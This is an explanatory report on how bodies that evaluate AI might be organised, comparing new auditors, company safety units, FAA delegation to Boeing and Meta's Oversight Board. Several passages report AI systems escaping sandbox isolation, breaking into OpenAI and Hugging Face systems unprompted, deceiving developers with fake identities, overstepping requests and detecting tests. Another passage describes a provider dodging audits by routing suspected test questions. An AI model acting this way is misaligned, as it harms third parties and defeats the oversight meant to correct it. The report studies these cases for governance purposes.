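# Institutional forms for bodies that evaluate AI: new organisations, company units, standards bodies and decentralised communities

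## What evaluation bodies do and the four forms they can take

An evaluation body is any organisation, unit or community that judges whether an AI system, or something the system produced, meets a standard. The standard may concern accuracy, resistance to misuse, dangerous skills such as helping with weapons, or almost anything else people want to know before relying on the system. In older industries, laboratories test electrical goods, auditors examine company accounts, and consumer groups buy products from shops and publish the faults they find. There is no agreement on which kind of body should evaluate AI.

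*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives an early overview of the options. It discusses how a society could hold AI systems to a standard of not stating falsehoods. This is a narrower subject than AI safety, but little in the paper's account of institutions depends on that standard. The same roles exist, for example, in evaluating whether a model will help someone make a pathogen.

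### The actors

Evans and colleagues distinguish five roles. A developer builds the system. A certifier examines it before release. A principal decides where the system runs and may set its goals, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. A user talks to the system. An adjudicator decides whether something the system said broke the standard.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot is both developer and principal, and there may be no certifier or adjudicator. The split between developer and principal matters most when something goes wrong. If the bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the developer may have built a careless system, or the bank may have told the chatbot to play the fee down. The chatbot may also have relied on a source that everyone had good reason to trust, in which case Evans and colleagues would penalise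 nobody.

### Certification, adjudication and active testing

Certification is a judgement, usually before release, that a whole system meets a standard. Adjudication happens after release, when a user reports an answer and an adjudicator decides whether the answer, or the system behind it, broke the standard. The two jobs have quite different requirements, which Evans and colleagues compare.

| | Certification | Adjudication |
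|---|---|---|
| Information | Full access to the system before release | Records of what the system said, with the context |
| Technical ability | A way to assess a whole system | A way to judge large numbers of statements quickly |
| Surroundings | Others treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to challenge, and violations bring punishment |
| Institution | A guarantee that the deployed system is the certified one | Means of gathering local evidence on a disputed statement |
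| Main danger | Certifiers who cannot assess new designs hold them back, or someone uses the process to demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor judgements stifle original ideas, or an interested group takes control and censors claim by claim |

The importance of "local evidence" is easy to underrate. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her building contains no asbestos, someone needs information about that particular building to check the answer.

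Active testing means probing a system already in use to find failures, then publishing them. Evans and colleagues compare it to the work of consumer protection bodies. Where the public can use a system, a tester may need only an ordinary account and does not have to wait for a complaint. Testing also helps the certifier, because a developer who releases a different system from the one certified is more likely to be caught, and it gives the adjudicator cases to decide.

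Evans and colleagues propose that adjudicators treat a "negligent falsehood" as a violation. This is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of its day could feasibly have recognised as such. To judge how likely a statement is to be false, the adjudicator may use everything known, including facts that surfaced after it was made. To judge negligence, the adjudicator might compare the statement with what similar systems say in the same situation. In the paper's example, a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim is negligent if nearly every comparable system would have said something more accurate, or "I don't know". The accused system's own capability does not matter, because a company could otherwise escape blame by deploying a weak system. The comparison does not work if every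 system in the trade is subject to the same incentive to exaggerate, and the adjudicator may then have to build its own system for comparison.

### How many tests a certifier needs

Suppose a system states a serious falsehood on 1 input in every 1,000. Evans and colleagues use that rate to argue that a certifier needs thousands of test inputs at minimum, and the arithmetic is short. The chance that one random input produces no failure is 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. The chance that n independent inputs all come out clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. A certifier who wants 95% confidence has to push that chance down to 5%:

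(1 − 0.001)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

A certifier needs about 3,000 clean tests in a row to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to roughly 4,700. Even 1 in 1,000 is not a strict limit, because a system that holds a million conversations a day would fail a thousand times a day at that rate. Excluding a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million clean tests.

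The tests also cost money. If each is a ten-minute conversation with a person, 3,000 of them take 500 hours, not counting grading. Evans and colleagues expect certifiers to automate much of this work. But automated testers may not behave like people, and a system that lies to customers could still tell the truth when tested.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs come from the same mix as real use, which is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, a system might handle ordinary questions perfectly but go wrong in 2% of long conversations with distressed users. If those conversations make up 5% of its traffic, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.05, which is 1 in 1,000 again. A certifier whose test set contains no such conversations will not detect the failure, whether it runs 3,000 tests or 300,000.

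A plain count also treats a slip and an outright lie alike. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and weighting it by (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a puts more weight on the worst falsehoods. Ten claims that score 0.9 together weigh as much as one that scores 0 when a = 1, but only a hundredth as much when a = 3. Instead of averaging, a certifier can search for the worst answer it can provoke. Systems probably can't pass such a search perfectly, so the paper proposes a weaker requirement that a system not lie to defend a mistake when asked follow-up questions.

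An adjudicator judges cases from real use, so it does not have to guess what real use looks like, but it rules only after the harm has happened. That hardly matters for a wrong opening time, but for a standard meant to prevent mass casualties, a verdict afterwards is worth very little. Complaints are also an incomplete source of cases, since a user who believed a falsehood has no reason to report it. Evans and colleagues suggest a compromise in which evaluators search a system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, if the users consent. The inputs then come from real use, though by the same arithmetic 300 conversations without falsehoods exclude only failure rates of 1 in 100 or worse.

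### Matching the deployed system to the certified one

A certificate covers the system that the certifier examined, but the company may be running a different one by the time someone uses it. Computer scientists use the term remote attestation for proving to someone at a distance what software a machine is running. Evans and colleagues knew of no general way to do this without trusting some part of the remote hardware or software. As a fallback, they suggested occasional audits with severe penalties, including loss of certification, for a company that deploys the wrong system. Users could also make four checks, though even together these wouldn't prove that they are talking to the certified model. They could check that a known company deployed the system, that the company claims certification for it, that a well-known body has certified one of the company's systems, and that nobody has ever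 revoked a certificate.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider might sell access to one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. It finds that outsiders who see only the text of the answers struggle to detect this, especially when the substitute closely resembles the original or the provider adapts to the audit. A provider could, for instance, recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

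Newer tests do better under controlled conditions. The test in *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models recall different things. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 of the substitutions that would save a provider money and raised no false alarms on the 16 controls. But it needs an official version of the model for comparison, so it suits a customer who suspects a reseller. A certifier who suspects the developer has no neutral reference unless it kept answers from the copy it certified.

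Results from the market are less clear. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested relays, services that resell access to several companies' models, and repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. It flagged six services in both rounds, but 7 of the 35 pairs of relay and model gained or lost a flag between rounds. Part of the difficulty is that "the same system" has no precise definition. An honest provider may run the advertised model with its own randomness settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who compares the service with a single reference set-up will mistake those choices for fraud. Before testing anything, a certifier has to decide whether its certificate covers the bare model or the model together with its instructions, filters and tools, and how much may change before the certificate lapses.

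Hardware can tie an audit result more firmly to the model people use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype built around a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted tests, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The sealed environment runs the tests, then signs a record that ties the result to a digital fingerprint of that exact model, and the record goes into a public log. Later, when a user sends a question, a sealed environment checks that the model it has loaded matches the fingerprint and returns a signed proof along with the answer.

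The prototype, which ran a small, compressed model, was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and produced fewer than 2 tokens a second. The uncompressed model on a graphics processor cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens and produced 202 a second. Schnabl and colleagues think that suitable processors could cut the overhead to about fivefold. Everyone involved would still have to trust the hardware's maker.

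*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and rated hardware attestation of a model's answers "near-term", roughly two to three years of integration work away. None of the four yet offers it through the interface customers use to reach its models. Purely cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for the largest models. The evaluation reports produced by three of the vendors' own tools carry no cryptographic signature, so readers have to take their integrity on trust. For now, certifiers have to fall back on audits and penalties, much as they did in 2021.

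### Who judges, and who has to submit

Much of the vocabulary for evaluating AI is older than AI. Standards specialists call this kind of evaluation conformity assessment. The British standards body BSI lists testing, inspection, certification and accreditation among its functions, and notes that a first, second or third party may carry them out. The first party is the maker, the second is the customer, and a third party is neither. An AI company's safety tests of its own products are first-party evaluation, while a hospital that tries out a chatbot before buying it is doing second-party evaluation.

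The international standards organisation ISO (2020) added separate terms for impartiality and independence when it revised its vocabulary. A body can be independent without being impartial. An outside firm with no ownership tie to a developer may still favour it if the developer is the firm's largest client.

Accreditation is a formal finding by an accreditor that a certifier, the body that judges an AI system, is competent and impartial. It gives buyers some reason to believe a certifier whose work they could never check, but an accredited certifier can still be wrong about a particular model.

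Standards can be optional or mandatory. Under an optional standard, developers seek a certificate to display, and the scheme depends on customer demand. Evans and colleagues doubt that demand alone would be enough, partly because customers who cannot detect every falsehood cannot easily pay to avoid them. A mandatory standard applies by default to every system in a domain, so users don't need to look for certificates. The domain could be a whole country, with licensed exceptions for research, or one line of business, such as AI that sells travel. It could also be an app store, so a mandatory standard does not require a government. A wider domain increases both the benefit of a good standard and the damage from a bad one.

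### The four forms

Evans and colleagues set out the possible forms of a certifier or adjudicator in a few lines, with an analogy for some of them.

One option is to create entirely new organisations. The paper's list gives no model for this option, but elsewhere the paper describes a hypothetical independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that specialises in judging whether systems mislead people and builds up a public record of its verdicts. A user could then ask a chatbot whether the AI Auditors would call the last three minutes of conversation misleading, and the answer could be checked against that record. Courts are another model, since they let each party argue its case and allow appeals. A new organisation can design its procedures for AI from the start, but it begins with no reputation and has only the access that developers or the law give it.

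Companies that control platforms could set up their own specialised evaluation units, similar to content moderation on Facebook. Such a unit has ready access to the records and can act on its findings the same day. It has no independence when it screens its own employer's model, but it has some when it screens other firms' systems, as an app store might do with chatbots, at least until the store sells a rival product.

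Existing standards bodies, governmental or private, could evaluate AI in addition to the products and services they already cover. They have established procedures and a name that buyers and officials recognise. However, there is a serious risk that their certifiers will not know how to evaluate a new design, because AI developers change their designs often and a standards body's expertise is mostly in other fields.

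Evaluation could also be decentralised, on the model of Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues credit Wikipedia with taking in new information quickly and drawing on many kinds of expertise. They also mention open-source software projects and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as an estimate of probability. It is also harder for a group with a stake in the outcome to control contributors it cannot easily find. But an open community cannot easily keep secrets, so a developer will hesitate to give it an unreleased model. A decentralised body therefore looks better suited to adjudication and active testing than to certification.

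There is no need to choose just one. Evans and colleagues speculate that having several bodies, with separate ones for certification and adjudication, would be more robust while the institutions are young, though each additional body is another that someone might capture.

### Credibility and truth

All four forms are open to the objection that an evaluation body has no direct access to the truth. It can only measure whether a system's statements pass its procedure, and a developer who wants the certificate will train the system to pass. So the certificate shows that the system is credible, in the sense that it rarely says anything the evaluators can recognise as badly wrong. If the evaluators share a popular error, a system that repeats the error will pass and one that contradicts it may fail.

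A "truthful" label could do harm by making people less wary. For example, a sales assistant might never misstate a warranty but mention only the repairs it covers, leaving the customer with the wrong idea. If certification stops crude lies and raises trust, a system with an incentive to mislead will use methods that the certificate does not cover.

Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism will make errors, which is why their standard formally targets "suspected falsehoods". They want evaluators to mark many judgements as provisional and keep revisiting them. They would also let a system contradict the consensus as long as it says that it is doing so. Their main defence against the misleading sales assistant is that a customer can ask a follow-up question about what the warranty leaves out, and a flat lie in reply would violate the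 standard. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a public question-and-answer session, Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) addressed a worry similar to the one about misplaced trust. They replied that the danger is real, but that the burden of proof is on anyone who would leave a problem unfixed for fear of complacency. They added that some regulation is likely anyway once AI systems have repeatedly deceived people in new ways.

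These replies answer the worry about the evaluators' ignorance better than the worry about the label. The paper itself drops the word "suspected" for convenience and mostly writes of "negligent falsehoods", which is the change the critic complains about. Follow-up questions help only customers who think to ask them. Neither side's argument settles whether certificates raise trust faster than they raise reliability, which is an empirical question. The objection also applies to safety, where "passed these tests on this date" is a much weaker claim than "safe".

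### Five questions

If a verdict is only as good as the procedure behind it, the details of that procedure matter more than the evaluator's name. Five questions reveal most of those details.

Evaluation bodies can differ in what evidence they see, who makes the judgements and who funds them. Outsiders may see only a system's answers, while a certifier with the developer's cooperation may also see how the system was trained. Evans and colleagues want evaluators who understand any important topic at least as well as the system they judge. In 2021 they thought groups of human experts could still do this for almost every question, but they expected that to end and proposed that trusted AI systems might then help to judge untrusted ones. Evaluators also need funding to get through a workload such as 3,000 conversations, but if their income depends on the developer, they have a reason to be lenient.

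Someone must hear appeals from developers who have evidence for a disputed statement and from users whose complaints were not resolved. Evans and colleagues imagine cheap automated checks for most complaints and an exhaustive investigation for a few. Finally, a verdict may lead to a published report, a revoked certificate, a fine, removal from a platform, or nothing. The paper advises keeping the expected penalty for breaking a standard above the cost of meeting it, because otherwise firms that comply are at a disadvantage.

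## Evaluation units inside AI companies

Employees of the company that built a frontier model do most of its pre-release testing, and other employees decide whether the results are good enough. Evans and colleagues compared such a unit to content moderation on Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, has moderated posts on an enormous scale for years and publishes figures on its mistakes.

### Content moderation on Facebook

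Meta's Community Standards set out what users may not post. Software scans posts for violations by detecting copies of known banned images and estimating how likely a new post is to break a rule. It removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful posts to human reviewers, who apply the written rules, starting with posts that are spreading fast or could do serious harm. Users can ask for another review if their post is removed, and a few cases go on to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside appeal body. In January 2025 Meta cut back its use of automated scanning, and it now generally waits for a user to report less serious violations before acting.

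Meta said in the same announcement that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what users posted. It thought one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, meaning the content had broken no rule. Meta later reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in 2025 were correct.

Those figures leave out the posts that Meta misses, which it estimates by sampling what users see. Meta had loosened its enforcement to make fewer mistakes, and mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%.

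AI companies can copy the written rules, automated first pass and human review used in Facebook's content moderation, but a release committee makes only a handful of decisions a year, too few to measure how often it is wrong. The incentives also differ. Safety staff at an AI company judge the product that funds their salaries, while Facebook's moderators judge strangers' posts, each worth almost nothing to Meta.

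### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI describes its procedure in two overlapping documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

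The testing team starts with automated tests that measure stand-ins for dangerous abilities, and it sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a new risk tier. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A low score can rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the team looks for further evidence, such as probing by human experts or slower tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to elicit its abilities. It has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because the tests could not rule this out.

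If the remaining risk looks acceptable, staff next write down why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their argument. OpenAI also publishes test results when it launches a model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it leaves alone a "honeypot", a planted target that it should not attack. Other tests check for deception, for instance by giving the model a broken search tool. OpenAI also simulated its own internal coding traffic to forecast how the model would misbehave at work. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, contributed alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends.

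The results then go up through the company. The published frameworks of the three best-known frontier developers assign the roles as follows.

| | OpenAI (2025 and 2026 frameworks) | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee | Internal councils on safety and responsibility |
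| Decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" internal governance body |
| Oversees | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | No separate trust or board committee named |

None of the three companies gives its testing team a veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject them. The board committee can halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow it, under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

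Anthropic's policy requires the company to tell its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a decision before acting on it. The trust's members hold no shares in the company. They can appoint a majority of its directors, so they could eventually change who runs it, but they don't rule on releases. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. At Google DeepMind, an internal body has to accept the written safety argument before a model with dangerous capabilities goes on general release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which person to hold responsible.

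The companies that wrote these rules can also change them. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for changing the *Frontier Governance Framework*, presents material changes to the board committee, and publishes them within 30 days. When the company revised the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it dropped persuasion from the risks it assesses before release and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and monitoring. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a new clause that lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to stay more protective than the rival, but the clause still allows a more careful developer to lower its standard in response to the least careful one.

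### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A company may still release a model after finding it dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, making it the first model to get that designation. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger safeguards for models in this category, during development as well as at release, and the company released the model after adding safeguards.

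Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to launch in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October, but on September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company made the decision because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

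OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best evidence so far that an internal unit can bind its company, mainly because the decision was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considered the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so such a stunt would have been a strange way to please them.

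The decision still proves less than it might seem. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the company gave up a month or two of sales rather than a product line. It's also unclear which rule the model broke. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no pass mark for deception and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". OpenAI's leaders seem to have used their judgement, and other leaders could have gone ahead with the release after reading the same results.

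Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it, since its competitors have a strong incentive to take advantage of a delay. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### What internal checks missed

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, when it had once given them months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true of the automated tests, but automation does little to speed up the expert probing that is supposed to follow a high score.

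A company can also change or disband its evaluation unit. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders had to rely on press reports and a company statement to learn whether a central part of the evaluation system still existed.

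The most serious known failure happened during testing. In 2026 OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking skills. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A release committee could not have prevented this, because the harm came before any release decision.

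Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that in March 2026 outside testers found gaps in how Anthropic monitored AI agents working inside the company.

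Internal review also let through behaviour that outsiders found alarming. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, noted that the model also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had consulted the institute, which contributed to the system card, but the company could still make the release decision itself.

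OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it. Staff turned the failures into new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step in a harmful plan can look harmless. Models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in real use. A certifier with only a standard question set would struggle to build such tests, because they are built from the company's own logs.

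Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A safety unit therefore has to compete with the rest of the company for computing power as well as time on the release schedule.

### Delegated certification in aviation

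In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It named aviation and nuclear power as models but doubted that anyone could yet make the safety argument as rigorous for AI. US aviation is a particularly useful comparison because manufacturers' own employees do much of the official safety work.

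An airline in the United States cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it delegates some of the work to a unit inside the manufacturer. The manufacturer divides the job into certification plans, each listing the regulations that some part of the aircraft must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA keeps some plans and hands the rest to the unit. Members of the unit stay on the company's payroll, but their findings that a part complies count as the FAA's. An FAA office supervises them, and the FAA issues the final certificate.

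The FAA delegated a larger share of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing as the project went on. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Roughly 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. A panel of international aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood the system well enough to judge it, partly because Boeing had not given the agency complete and up-to-date information. The panel also heard of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit.

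The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the fullest account in September 2020. It reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, so moving every decision to the regulator would not have solved the whole problem.

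A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. Congress kept it, but in December 2020 passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to protect the unit's members and give the FAA more control over them. The FAA now approves individual members and assigns advisers they can consult. Managers who interfere with a member's official work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to a system like MCAS, and their employees have whistleblower protection. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

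### Access and speed against independence

The 737 MAX inquiries weaken the simplest argument for internal evaluation, which is that insiders know more. Employees whose job was to act for the regulator had the simulator result, but it still didn't reach the regulator. Having access to evidence doesn't give evaluators a reason to pass on bad news about their employer.

Access also lets evaluators inside an AI company work quickly. An internal team can test a half-trained model, read the logs of an incident the same afternoon, and get a system switched off without negotiating a contract. An outside evaluator must ask for each of these. Even a government agency with legal authority may be badly outnumbered, as the FAA was at Boeing. Internal evaluation is therefore hard to do without, particularly for harms that can occur during training or testing.

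But AI companies have adopted only part of the aviation arrangement. The FAA delegated authority to Boeing's unit, could take that authority back, and had to certify the aircraft before it entered service. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it analyses for itself whether an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting to the authorities. Jackson noted that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

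In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to companies "checking their own homework" and want outside auditors to examine the decision process as well as the models. They also don't want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the skill and speed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to let outside evaluators work on its premises. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make one senior safety employee formally answerable for such evaluators' findings, with unresolved concerns going to a body such as OpenAI's board committee or Anthropic's trust. That would make it harder for executives to suppress a warning, though the board would still have to act on it.

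Some of the aviation reforms need no regulator. For example, a developer could bar managers from interfering with safety staff, or survey those staff about pressure and publish the answers. Boeing's later experience suggests that such measures help but do not remove the problem. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 act reviewed Boeing's unit after the company had reorganised its management. The panel found fewer opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate against unit members through pay and layoff rankings.

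## Appeal bodies that review company decisions

Boeing's managers could retaliate against the engineers who acted for the FAA because they controlled those engineers' pay. A company has no such power over the members of an appeal body, because it does not employ them. In this form of adjudication, the members hear complaints about decisions the company has already made and can reverse some of them.

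The best-documented example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and published its first rulings in January 2021. According to Meta, current and former employees and employees' spouses cannot sit on the Board, and the company cannot fire a member.

### One case before the Oversight Board

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". She had not said this. The video looked realistic, but the sound did not quite match the movements of her face. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported the video for bullying, but Meta's software did not rank it highly enough for human review. Both appealed to Meta, and again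 no human reviewed the video.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can go to the Board, whether Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported. The person who appeals need not be the victim, and in this case it was the other person who had reported the post. Meta can also refer difficult cases to the Board.

The Oversight Board takes very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 and issued just over 50 decisions. It favours cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to its *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026).

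Once the Board picks a case, Meta's specialists examine the post, sometimes for the first time. In this case, they decided that the video could stay up without a label. They reasoned that the rule against unwanted manipulated images does not protect public figures such as the councillor, and that the video accused only some refugees of rape. None of the outside organisations that Meta relies on for warnings had flagged the video as false and dangerous. Fact-checkers, whom Meta has replaced with user notes in the United States, had not reviewed it. Meta also thought the video was satire and had reached too few people to deceive the public. If Meta changes its mind at this stage, the Board can publish a short "summary" decision. The Board also has an expedited procedure for emergencies, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

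A panel of members then studies the file. The public had 14 days to comment on the councillor's case. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, from June 2026, shows in more detail what a panel sees. An Instagram user had complained about a clip, saying it used AI to impersonate a friend. The panel had the user's statement, 13 public comments, advice from experts and Meta's answers to all its questions. Meta said it had no sign that the woman was a real person, because she had not reported the video herself. The user's statement explained that she had already closed her account, which a reviewer who saw only the post could not have known.

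Even so, the Board could not independently establish how the clip was made. Meta was not yet detecting at scale the hidden data that marks AI-generated videos, and the person who posted the clip had not disclosed any use of AI. The Board had to rely on the complaint, and in its decision it called the video "reportedly" AI-generated.

On September 17, 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor's video. The majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, which Meta's rule on hateful conduct forbids. A minority read it as an attack on the councillor's supposed opinions and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech. The members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. Most favoured a "High Risk AI" label, while some preferred a milder label and others removal. The ruling came 17 weeks after the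 Board picked the case and about ten months after the video was posted. By then the album containing the video had more than 5,000 views.

### What Meta has to obey

The order to remove the video binds Meta, but the Board's policy recommendations do not. Meta only has to respond to them within 60 days. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations across this case and another deepfake case that the Board decided at the same time. In the councillor's case, the majority wanted Meta to use its "high risk" labels more widely, increase the penalties for accounts that keep sharing deceptive AI content, and publish more data on when it applies labels.

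Even the Board's "binding" rulings are binding only in the sense that Meta has promised to comply. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that the rulings "technically bind no one" because the Board has no formal legal authority. Meta does take the promise seriously. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026, updated in May), Meta said it would implement the Board's decision, whatever it turned out to be. But removing one video hardly affects Meta. A new labelling rule could affect millions of posts, and the Board can only advise on such rules.

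Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board by December 2025 (Turner, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, 2026). The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists "implementation or progress" for 74% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board counts a recommendation as implemented only after Meta supplies proof. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* describes about 75% as implemented, but "progress" includes unfinished work, so the share that Meta has fully carried out is probably lower.

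The Board and Meta also disagree about what counts as carrying out a recommendation. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to gather its rules on sexualised deepfakes under one policy. Meta considers this done, while the Board considers the recommendation "reframed". The Board also asked Meta to replace the word "photoshop" in one of those rules with a broader term for manipulated media. Almost two years later, Meta said it was still updating the language.

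### The trust that pays for the Board

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust. The company cannot take back the money it puts in, and trustees use it to pay the Board's costs. Meta committed $130 million in 2019, when it was still called Facebook, and added $150 million in 2022. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the May 2026 top-up at $13 million. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the top-up secures the Board's operations through 2028.

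The trust protects members in any single case, because Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing money it has already paid in. It gives much less protection over several years, since the Board needs more money from Meta or another funder to keep working in 2029.

### Offers to AI companies

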